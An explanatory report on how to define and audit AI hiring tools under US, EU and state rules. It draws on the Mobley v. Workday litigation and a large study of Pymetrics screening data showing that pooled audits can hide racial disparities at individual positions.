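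The provider, usually the vendor, has most of the duties. It must manage risks, examine its data for possible bias, document the system, make it suitably accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. For hiring systems, the provider normally does this check itself, without an outside auditor.

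The employer is the "deployer", the organization that uses the system. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it is using the system. An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties.

The unit is therefore a system with a stated purpose, assessed before any employer has used it on real applicants. In a conformity assessment, an assessor could find the resume scorer well built and documented without learning how many women the retailer's pass mark excludes. The Act has no special rule for dividing a suite, so an assessor has to begin with the purposes and system boundaries in the vendor's documents, then check whether they match what the software does.

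EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, giving vendors and employers 16 more months to prepare.

### California: two definitions in one state

California's employment discrimination regulations, in force since October 2025, define an "automated-decision system" as any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit, such as a job, or helps a person make one. The regulations' examples include directing job advertisements at particular groups, screening resumes, scoring games and analyzing a candidate's voice or facial expressions in an interview.

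The regulations can cover a process regardless of how much weight the employer gives its output or whether it uses machine learning. They cover the certificate filter, the retailer's resume scorer and interview scorer, and probably its outreach program. They also cover agents that recruit or screen applicants on an employer's behalf, which can include vendors.

The regulations do not require an audit, but they make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defense. The quality, date and scope of the testing all matter, so an employer sued over the interview scorer would gain little from an audit that covered only the resume scorer.

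California's privacy regulator has adopted a second, much narrower definition, which applies from January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that automated decision-making technology under these rules must substantially replace human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

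The retailer's resume scorer meets this narrower definition because no one reviews the rejections. The interview scorer falls outside it if the hiring manager understands the grade, considers other information and can reach a different result. Approving whatever the scorer recommends would not count as human involvement. The rules also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million.

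Businesses covered by the privacy rules must generally let people opt out of the technology or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for a tool used in a hiring decision only to assess an applicant's ability to perform, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. To rely on the exception, the retailer would need evidence about the resume scorer itself, not just good overall hiring figures.

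### Colorado: technology that influences a decision

Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) broadly defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Most duties apply only to "covered ADMT", which must "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as whether to hire an applicant.

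An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or narrowing the options. As in New York City, the same software may be covered at one employer and not at another. But the threshold is lower than New York City's, because an output does not have to outweigh every other factor.

New York City does not require an audit of the retailer's interview scorer, because its grade counts for exactly half. But the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) use almost the same arrangement to illustrate the notice owed to rejected applicants. In the example, an employer gives equal weight to an automated score and its interviewers' scores, and has to explain this to the unsuccessful candidate.

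Coverage is less certain when people do more of the work. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two standards Colorado considered. The first would have excluded an output only if its effect was trivial or incidental. The second also excludes an output when independent factors played a significantly larger role. Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the interim draft of October 6 adopted the second, more lenient standard.

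Under the interim draft, the state will also presume that the output materially influenced the decision if the output concerns the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agrees with it. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who reads an application carefully and reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption.

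The objection has some merit, but the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. The employer is also better placed than a rejected applicant to know how the recruiter decided. According to Crenshaw, the employer might also rebut the presumption by showing that it applies a hard cut-off consistently. That leaves some doubt about how the final rules would treat the retailer's pass mark, although the statute plainly counts scoring as a way to influence a decision.

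Colorado's law excludes advertising and "search" from consequential decisions, so it probably does not cover the outreach program. The statute does not define "search", which makes it less clear whether the law covers a tool that ranks people in a resume bank. The law also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarize, translate or organize information for human review. The retailer's transcription program fits this description poorly because it sends its text to another program.

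Under the law, a company that makes a component for use in covered ADMT can also be a developer, unless it did not know about that use. The maker of the transcription program could therefore have duties if it supplied the program as part of the interview scorer. The August draft would also have required a company that builds another firm's covered ADMT into its own product to obtain the original developer's documents and make them available to customers. An assessor could use these documents to identify which tools a suite contains and who built them.

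None of this requires a bias audit. Fisher Phillips notes that the 2024 law's requirements for impact assessments and risk management programs are gone. Developers must instead describe a tool's intended uses, training data and known limits, and tell employers about important updates. Employers must notify applicants that they use covered ADMT. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they must explain the role the ADMT played and how to request further details, including the tool's name, version and developer. A rejected applicant can also ask for a human review where commercially reasonable.

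The August draft went further and would have required the explanation to cover the role of human reviewers and any other automated systems. If other tools had also affected the result, an employer could not have complied by describing only the resume scorer. This resembles the condition that Sloane and colleagues attached to their rule, since the explanation centers on one tool but also covers the people and other systems around it.

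The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, though a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state must adopt its rules by the same date, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. Fisher Phillips notes that the August draft left open who has the employer's duties when a staffing agency runs the software.

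### The units side by side

An audit that met New York City's requirements would cover one of the retailer's four programs. The retailer would need evidence about at least two of them to defend itself in California, and its vendors would probably have to document three in the European Union. An assessor should therefore identify the rule that applies before deciding how to divide the software for audit, and check the employer's settings as well as the vendor's description.

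| Rule | Unit | Stages covered | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An AEDT, as a particular employer uses it | Any screening after a person applies; not outreach or resume-bank searches | Employer or employment agency |
| US Uniform Guidelines | The total selection process first, then its components if the total shows adverse impact | All selection stages; not recruitment | Employer or other user of the procedure |
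| US Title VII, after *Teal* and the 1991 Act | Each challenged practice, or the whole process if its elements cannot be separated | Any employment practice with a disparate impact | Employer; possibly a vendor acting as its agent |
| EU AI Act | An AI system with an intended purpose | Recruitment and selection, including targeted advertising | Provider for design, documents and assessment; deployer for use and oversight |
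| California employment regulations | An automated-decision system that makes or helps with a decision | All stages, including targeted advertising | Employer and its agents |
| California privacy regulations | Technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement | Decisions to provide or deny a job | Business above the size or data thresholds |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | ADMT that materially influences a consequential decision, and components made for it | Decisions about access to or selection for a job; not advertising or "search" | Developer for documents; employer for notices, records and human review |

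## Dividing a suite into separate tools

One product name can cover several tools, so an assessor who knows which law applies still has to identify the tools inside the product the employer bought. Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, sells an add-on called HiredScore. Workday (2024) advertised it as a way to find the applicants who best match an opening, search past applicants for people who might suit a new one, and show candidates other jobs they qualify for. The first of these functions is screening, and the other two are sourcing.

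An assessor can break such a product down in four steps:

1. List every function that touches candidates.
2. Place each function at a stage of the hiring funnel.
3. Record its input, output, builder, version and settings, and who acts on the output.
4. Split or join the functions until each entry is one tool at one stage.

This procedure combines ideas from the matrix that Sloane and colleagues designed, vendors' documents and the arguments in a lawsuit against Workday. It is not an established standard, and another careful assessor could divide the same suite differently, so it helps to write down the reason for each split or join.

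### Making the inventory

A function is one thing the software does to or about a candidate, such as inviting, scoring, rejecting or summarizing. Functions that nobody would call artificial intelligence are the easiest to miss. Workday (2026) explains in its July manual for HiredScore how an employer can choose the columns and filters in the dashboard where hiring managers review candidates. If a manager filters out everyone without a degree, an applicant can miss out on the job even though every model in the suite graded her highly.

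An assessor can build the list by following a test application from start to finish and noting everything that happens to it. The assessor should also ask recruiters which features they use, since they may ignore some that the employer pays for. The vendor may be able to help too; Workday, for example, acknowledged in court that it can see which customers have enabled its AI features.

A tool's hiring stage depends on where the employer uses its output, whatever the vendor calls the product. HiredScore's Fetch feature suggests past applicants or current employees for an open job, so it is a sourcing tool even though it comes with a screening feature. If an employer uses one output at two stages, the inventory needs two entries for it.

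Some of the details in the third step change often. The HiredScore manual has release notes for March, May, June and July 2026, so the name "HiredScore" without a date does not identify a version. Settings can change even faster. An employer can turn HiredScore's grading feature, Spotlight, on or off for all the openings it supports. When Fetch searches current employees, the employer can set a maximum distance, a minimum performance rating and a minimum time in the current role. Two employers with the same version could therefore get very different lists of people. According to the manual, settings submitted through HiredScore's new setup screens override the old ones, including custom rules and filters. An assessor who doesn't save a dated copy of the settings may be unable to find out later which ones applied to a particular applicant.

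The builder matters because a suite can include other companies' work. One HiredScore option adds leads from the staffing company Randstad to Fetch's recommendations. An auditor who examined only the employer's own records would not know where those leads came from.

For the last detail, the assessor should name the person or program that acts on the output and say whether the action is automatic. The description "the recruiter sees a score" is incomplete if the software has already rejected everyone below a certain score.

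#### The TARAI Index

An assessor can find some of the necessary information in the Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI Index, a free public database of more than 100 products. Simpson and Sloane (2025) explain in *The Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI (TARAI) Index* that users can sort the products by hiring stage and see what each one automates, for example whether it only schedules interviews or also ranks candidates. The index also records the vendor's claims, the assumptions behind them and how clearly the vendor explains its AI. Several rows of the seven-element matrix, which Sloane also helped design, correspond to information in the index.

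The index is most useful for the first two steps. If it describes a product as ranking candidates but the employer says the product only stores resumes, the assessor knows to ask about the discrepancy. The index can also help an employer compare rival products before buying one.

The index's main limit is that its product information comes from marketing material. Simpson and Sloane put this material in context with more than 100 interviews with recruiters, other personnel staff and developers, but these interviews do not establish how a product works at a particular employer. Marketing material also cannot show which version the employer runs, which features it has turned on or where it has set the pass mark. Vendors also have little reason to advertise a dull function such as a dashboard filter. An index entry is therefore a list of claims to check against the manual and the settings, and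 with the people who use the product.

### When to split and when to join

Four differences between functions are reasons to treat them as separate tools:

- **Output:** each function produces a result that a person or another program can act on.
- **Purpose:** the functions serve different stages or depend on different claims about candidates.
- **Training data:** the models learned from different data and may therefore have different faults.
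- **Switch:** the employer can turn one function off and keep using the other.

Two conditions are reasons to join functions:

- **Hidden result:** one function passes its result straight to the other, and no person or other program uses it.
- **Dependence:** the functions cannot run apart.

The output test deserves the most weight. If a recruiter or a program acts on a result, that result can help or hurt candidates, and an auditor can measure the effect. Different training data is a weaker reason to treat two components as separate tools. A program that extracts text from resumes and a model that ranks them have usually learned from different data, but auditing them together makes sense if only the ranking model uses the extracted text.

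If a function can be switched off separately, an auditor may be able to run the same applications with it on and then off, and see which results change. If the audit finds a problem, the employer can switch off that function and keep using the rest of the suite.

Treating several tests as one tool could let a vendor avoid scrutiny of a weak test by hiding its result. Suppose a vendor combines a typing test and a personality score into one rating and shows recruiters only the rating. By the hidden-result test, these would be one tool, but the two parts depend on unrelated claims. The auditor should ask the vendor for the separate scores and examine each if they exist. If the vendor did not keep them, the auditor can measure the effect of the combined rating but should report that the evidence does not support either part by itself. A similar legal question is whether the elements of a hiring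 process can be separated for analysis, but an auditor, unlike a rejected applicant, can ask for better records before an employer uses the software.

An assessor can also split a suite too finely. Some products give a sub-score for each of many skills, and treating every sub-score as a tool would produce many small audits with misleading results. If an auditor tests 20 independent sub-scores for a gap between men and women, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If recruiters see and use only the total score, testing the total is better.

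### Resume parsers

Sloane and colleagues gave the resume parser as an example of a single tool. Whether it needs its own audit depends on what happens to the fields it extracts.

A parser that only extracts fields doesn't reject anyone, so it has no selection rate, but its errors can still lower an applicant's rank. If only the ranking model uses the fields, the auditor should test the parser as part of the ranker. To do this, the auditor submits resumes in different layouts and file formats, compares the extracted fields with the originals, and checks whether any errors change the ranking.

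The parser should get its own accuracy audit if several tools use its fields or recruiters search them directly. An error could then affect applicants in several places, and an audit of one ranker would find only some of the harm. The parser still has no selection rate, so the audit would mainly measure how often it gets each field right and whose resumes it misreads.

A parser that filters is a screening tool and needs an audit of its own results. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the parser discards every resume in which it doesn't find a required license. It passes 120 women and 160 men:

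impact ratio for women = (120 / 200) ÷ (160 / 200) = 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75

A ranking model then advances half of each remaining group, 60 women and 80 men. An auditor who starts counting at the ranker will calculate an impact ratio of 1.0 and miss the gap. To find the cause of the gap, the auditor should read a sample of the discarded resumes. If many of them mention the license, the parser is failing to detect it. If they don't, the employer should ask whether the job really requires it.

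Some parsers filter out applicants by accident. When a parser can't read a file, the system may put the application in a separate folder. If a recruiter reads the resumes in that folder, the parser has only caused some extra work, but if nobody does, it has rejected those applicants, even though the vendor may not describe it as a screening tool.

Workday's Candidate Skills Match combines parsing and scoring in one feature. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes the company's description of how the feature parses a job posting and an application, extracts the skills from each, and determines how well they match. It then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or as "pending" or "unable to score". If recruiters use only this result, the parser and the scoring model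 are one tool.

An auditor of such a feature should count unscored applicants as well as scored ones, because recruiters who start with the strongest matches may never reach the unscored applicants. If the auditor leaves out everyone marked "unable to score", the selection rate will cover only people whose applications the software could process.

### An example suite

Suppose a hotel chain buys a software suite from one vendor to hire receptionists. The vendor calls it a single "hiring assistant" in its brochure, but an assessor finds that it has five functions. The suite and its settings are invented.

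| Function | Stage | Input | Output | Builder and version | Chain's settings | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach matcher | Sourcing | Job description; vendor's database of jobseekers | List of people to invite | Vendor, version 3.1 | 500 invitations per opening, within 30 miles | Software sends the invitations |
| Resume parser | Screening | Resume file | Fields for jobs, dates, education and languages | Another company, version 8.0 | Standard | Ranking model only |
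| Ranking model | Screening | Parser's fields; job description | Score from 0 to 100 | Vendor, version 5.2 | Reject below 60 | Software rejects; recruiters review the others |
| Chat-interview scorer | Interviewing | Typed answers to six questions | Score from 1 to 5 | Vendor's instructions, version 2.4, on another company's language model | Flag scores below 3 | Recruiters decide who advances |
| Candidate summary | Selection | Original resume; ranking score; chat answers | Half-page summary | Vendor's instructions, version 1.7, on the same language model | Show the ranking score | Hiring manager chooses whom to meet |

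The outreach matcher is a separate tool because it has its own output and affects people who have not applied and may never hear of the job. An auditor would compare how often it invites suitable people from different groups in the database. New York City would not require this audit, because its law covers only people who have applied, but the chain has good reason to want one if few of its applicants are women or older people.

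The parser and the ranking model count as one tool, the resume ranker, although the tests conflict. Different companies built the two parts, and the parser could run without the ranking model. But only the ranking model uses the parser's fields, so the score is the first result that affects an applicant. The auditor should test everything from the resume file to the rejection cutoff of 60, including the accuracy of the fields. If the vendor later changed the candidate summary to use the same fields, the parser would need its own accuracy audit.

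The chat-interview scorer is a third tool. It relies on its own claim, that typed answers show how well someone would deal with guests. The chatbot that asks the questions belongs to the same tool because the scorer cannot run without the answers. If the chatbot's wording confuses some applicants, they may get low scores for reasons unrelated to the job.

The candidate summary also needs its own audit, even though it has no score or pass mark. The hiring manager may never read the full resume, so an omission can decide the outcome. An auditor can compare a sample of summaries with the original material and count the errors and omissions. They can also submit the same application under different names to see whether the wording changes. The share of candidates managers choose is worth measuring, but it reflects the managers' judgment as well as the summary.

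The chain uses this suite's ranking score twice. At screening, it applies a pass mark, so an applicant who scores 61 advances just like one who scores 95. At selection, the manager sees both scores. Evidence for the pass mark may not justify preferring the applicant who scored 95, so the second use needs its own entry and evidence. The chain could instead hide the score from the manager.

### One language model at several stages

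The chat-interview scorer and the candidate summary use the same language model, but auditing the model once would not cover both. Each configured use needs its own audit, which should cover the model together with its instructions, the information it receives, the form of its output, and the person or program that acts on the result.

The two uses can go wrong in different ways. The scorer's instructions might lead it to reward long answers, which would hurt applicants who write English slowly. The summary's instructions might lead it to open with a gap in employment that the manager would otherwise have ignored. The summaries could describe women and men differently even if their chat scores are equal.

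Some evidence about the model is still useful for both uses. If a general test shows that the model reacts to names, the auditor should look for the same reaction in the scores and the summaries. But a good result is not enough, because instructions can introduce a bias that the test did not reveal. If the supplier updates the model, the vendor should retest both uses, even if its own instructions haven't changed. The inventory should therefore record the versions of both the language model and the vendor's instructions.

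People should also give less weight to agreement between two tools that share a model. If a summary praises an applicant's manner and the chat score is 5, a single misreading could explain both, because the same model produced them from the same answers. The hiring manager might still take them as two independent opinions.

Sometimes a vendor obtains a score and a summary with a single request to the model. Neither can then be produced without the other, which is a reason to treat them as one tool. But if recruiters act on the score and a manager acts on the summary, the auditor should measure them separately and record that they share a configuration. If an agent chooses its own steps, they are harder to list in advance, so the auditor needs logs of what the agent did for a sample of job openings.

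Suites can also grow after an employer buys them. UC Today's *Workday Faces Landmark Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Feature* notes that Workday added Paradox, a conversational system for managing applicants, to its range in 2026. An employer that adds such a system should redo its inventory, because new functions may use the output of existing ones.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A federal court in California is considering whether to treat several of Workday's features together. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that employers rejected him every time. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge, Rita Lin, dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let his disparate-impact claims go ahead.

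The case now concerns three features:

| Feature | What it does | Stage | Original builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares skills in an application with those in a job posting | Screening | Workday |
| Spotlight | Grades how well an application matches an opening | Screening | HiredScore |
| Fetch | Finds past applicants or current employees for other openings | Sourcing | HiredScore |

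#### The arguments for common treatment

The plaintiffs argue that Workday's AI screening products are a single policy that harms older applicants. In September 2026, they asked the court to let them sue on behalf of much larger groups of applicants. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports their claim that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces, and so may reproduce racial and other biases. Workday disputes this. If the plaintiffs are right, features with different names could have the same bias.

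In May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily accepted the argument for common treatment in a collective action (a lawsuit that people must choose to join) on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. The judge found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Seyfarth notes that the court mostly referred to this system in general terms and did not define it.

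Workday objected that employers choose whether to turn its AI features on. Judge Lin replied that the collective includes only people whose applications the AI had processed. It excludes people whom an employer sorted only by its own criteria, because Workday's software would then be no different from a spreadsheet. An assessor can use the same distinction in an inventory by recording whether each result came from the vendor's model or from a rule the employer wrote.

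Workday also argued that a feature's effect could vary between employers. The judge answered that such variation is common in large discrimination cases and does not prevent people from suing together. In an earlier case, Costco wanted the court to examine promotions region by region, and some regions showed no sign of discrimination. The court still accepted nationwide statistics because the company set its promotion practices centrally.

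The comparison with Costco works well for one feature used by many employers. It is less convincing for several features, because Costco's regions shared promotion practices, while Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight may evaluate applicants using different facts. According to a July 2025 letter to the court, cited in PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*, Spotlight considers factors such as location, education and years of experience, while Candidate Skills Match focuses mainly on skills.

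The ruling also did not establish that the features work alike. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard at this stage as a "low bar". The plaintiffs had to make substantial allegations of a common policy. The immediate result was that other applicants would be notified of the case. Judge Lin said Workday was free to show later that its AI does not operate in a unified way.

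The parties also disputed the list of tools. The May order discussed Workday Assessment Connector, which the plaintiffs say learns which candidates an employer dislikes and recommends fewer people like them. Workday's lawyers said it only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but they offered no evidence at the time. An auditor who found such a connector in a suite would have to list the programs it connects to before deciding whether the connector itself affects anyone.

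#### Workday's arguments for separate treatment

In July 2025, Workday tried to keep HiredScore out of the collective action. It argued that HiredScore, which it had acquired only in April 2024, was a separate product on a separate technology platform. Workday also said, according to HR Dive, that HiredScore can run with any applicant tracking software. But Judge Lin included HiredScore because it was part of Workday's job application platform as the earlier order had defined it. She left the differences between the scoring algorithms for a later stage of the case.

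Workday returned to those differences in two filings on November 10, 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes. One opposes the proposed class action, and the other asks the court to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject.

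If Workday's description is accurate, the tests above favor treating the features as three tools. They have separate outputs, training data and switches, and Fetch also works at a different stage. The distinction has practical consequences. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men go through each of two screening features. One feature recommends 500 women and 500 men, and the other recommends 300 women and 500 men:

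combined impact ratio = (800 / 2,000) ÷ (1,000 / 2,000) = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

The combined ratio just meets the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio for the second feature is 0.6. An auditor who reported only the combined ratio would hide a serious problem and would not tell the vendor which feature to repair.

That doesn't settle the legal question in Workday's favor. The court has to decide whether the applicants' claims have enough in common to be heard together, and it could decide that they do even if experts calculate results for each feature. The plaintiffs also have a good statistical reason to want combined results. If several features each put the same group at a small disadvantage, a larger set of data is more likely to reveal the disadvantage.

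Workday argues that its features made no difference because the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because most applications end that way with or without AI. According to figures the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness, employers using its recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. A more informative test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced with a feature on and with it off. But Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age, and that their expert did not analyze the data.

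In June 2026, Judge Lin let most of the plaintiffs' recent additions to the case proceed (Insurance Journal, 2026). Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, notes that one surviving claim concerns indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history. To test that claim, an auditor would have to find out which features use employment dates and how they use them, which a result for "Workday's AI" as a whole would not show.

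The court has not yet decided whether the three features belong together for the rest of the case. Judge Lin is scheduled to hear both of Workday's November requests on March 9, 2027. If Workday succeeds in breaking up the collective, the members would have to pursue their age claims individually.

In a statement that Sellers quotes, Workday said that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. But if, as Workday argues, a feature's effect depends on how each customer configures and uses it, the vendor's tests cannot show what happened to applicants at a particular employer.

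## Choosing whose data to count: position, employer or vendor

An auditor who has identified a tool and its hiring stage still has to decide which applicants to count. Many employers may use the same product, each to fill several positions (a position is one opening or type of job at one employer). The product may also contain many models. Between 2018 and 2022, Pymetrics used 555 models to screen applicants for 1,746 positions, all under one product name. An auditor could calculate selection rates for one position, for everyone who applied to one employer, or for applicants to all the vendor's customers combined, and the results could differ.

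### How pooling hides a disparity

A pooled audit adds together data from several positions or employers before calculating any rates. Suppose a tool screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two positions:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Position B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
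| Both, pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule at both positions, against white applicants at A and against Black applicants at B. Each gap is almost three standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But when the two positions are pooled, the ratio is 1.0. Black people who applied only for position B don't benefit from the high pass rate at A, much as the candidates who failed the test in *Connecticut v. Teal* didn't benefit from the promotions that followed.

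Pooling positions can also hide a gap at one position when no other position has an opposite gap. Suppose a tool recommends 30 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for one position, and 60 of 100 from each group for each of nine others. The ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate is 0.5 at the first position, but the pooled ratio is 0.57 ÷ 0.60, or 0.95.

Pooling can cause false alarms too. Suppose a tool selects 80% of every group at one position and 20% of every group at another. If 100 Black and 300 white people apply for the first, and 300 Black and 100 white people apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 35% for Black applicants and 65% for white applicants, an impact ratio of about 0.54. The gap comes entirely from who applied where, since the tool selects both groups at the same rate within each position.

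### The Pymetrics study

The largest study of a hiring tool in use found a disparity that pooling the data had hidden. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 156 employers, most of them large companies. Pymetrics had screened every application.

Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 people already doing the job from randomly chosen players in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, a position drew 2,404 applications and the model did not recommend 41.8% of them. Given these figures, the researchers assumed that employers would usually reject anyone the model did not recommend.

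They calculated selection rates for all positions together and then tested each position separately:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
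| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The pooled ratios are all well above 0.8, which agrees with an earlier analysis by Pymetrics's researchers. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, the new study disputed the company's decision to combine everyone, not its arithmetic. Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

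The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data to test for Black applicants, not of all 1,746. The 25.87% is a share of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives it as a share of applicants. By the paper's count, 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one affected position. The employers' association DirectEmployers points out that a quarter of Black applicants did not necessarily suffer discrimination, since many of those who applied to an affected position were still recommended. The researchers estimated that 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have been recommended if those groups had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group.

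In an interview for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (Smith 2026, *Q&A*), Bana explained the masking with the example of a model that favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs, and said the team had found roughly this pattern. The counts suggest that dilution by positions with no adverse impact mattered more than cancellation between positions with opposite effects. Only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, compared with 82 for Black applicants, and most had no adverse impact on either group. Even in the pooled figures, Black applicants' selection rate was 5.8 percentage points below white applicants', and with more than 150,000 applications from Black people, chance cannot plausibly explain that gap.

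Grouping the positions by occupation still hid adverse impact in some individual positions. For computer and mathematical jobs, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions tested had an adverse impact on them. Of the named occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had combined ratios below 0.8 for Black and Asian applicants.

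Combining men and women also hid adverse impact on Black women. The researchers found adverse impact on women at 17 positions and on men at one when they analyzed gender alone. When they analyzed race and gender together, they found that 43.84% of applications from Black women went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women.

#### How the researchers tested each position

A position counted as having an adverse impact only if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The researchers also excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. That minimum removes the least reliable results, but 30 is still a very small sample. Suppose 15 Black and 15 white people apply, and the tool recommends 4 of the Black applicants and 9 of the white applicants. The ratio is 0.44, but the gap is not significant by the researchers' test. A small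 position may therefore pass only because it had too few applicants for the gap to be significant.

Testing hundreds of positions creates the opposite risk, false alarms, so the researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to limit false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. It ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and sets a threshold for each rank. In a set of 772 tests, the 82nd result would meet its threshold only if chance would produce it no more than about 0.5% of the time (82 ÷ 772 × 5%).

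Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) would have had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues note that this higher figure may be equally relevant to law enforcement, since an agency can investigate a single employer. An employer needs the correction if it tests 50 positions, but not if it tests only one.

Race data were missing for 59.83% of applicants, partly because employers decided whether Pymetrics could ask. The researchers did not guess anyone's race. They expect their results to understate the number of people and positions affected, because they could not count people who gave no answer or positions with too few answers. This argument is good for the counts but weaker for the percentages, which could be higher or lower among the positions they couldn't test.

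The data run from December 2018 to December 2022, so they describe models that employers may no longer use. Many applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule may have no legal force. The researchers applied the same cut-off everywhere, though some employers divided applicants into more tiers. If an employer interviewed only the top tier, its real impact ratio could have been quite different.

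The study did not measure whether the games predict job performance. To learn more, Bana advised employers to check whom the tool screens out for each position and, ideally, to let a random sample of applicants past it and see how they do.

### Why the earlier audit reached a different result

The Northeastern University audit, which Pymetrics funded in 2020, covered models before launch, not the results of real applicants. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how the auditors checked whether the company's code tested every model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it. The auditors tried to get a biased model through by supplying manipulated data about current employees, but failed. The audit's original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, concluded that the process "does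 result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule".

The test behind that conclusion used a "bias group" of past players, not the job's applicants. This group typically had more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each protected group. Pymetrics matched the players to the job by language, device and sometimes region, but applicants for a financial analyst job may still play the games differently from a general sample. A model can therefore pass the test with the bias group and fail it with real applicants.

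Wilson and colleagues recognized this risk. Pymetrics told them that it retested models on real applicants every year and replaced any that failed. They considered this a reasonable safeguard, but checking it was outside the scope of their audit. The later study shows that passing before launch did not guarantee that a model would pass on real applicants. It doesn't prove that the safeguard failed, because some of the 82 positions may have used models that Pymetrics went on to replace.

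*Can AI be Accountable?* (October 2025) still cited the audit as an example of accountable AI done well. The praise is fair for how the auditors worked, because they published their contract and budget and listed what they had not examined.

### New York City's data rules

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) allows a bias audit to use data from one employer or several. The audit must normally use historical data, meaning results from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on an audit that includes other employers' data if the employer gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool.

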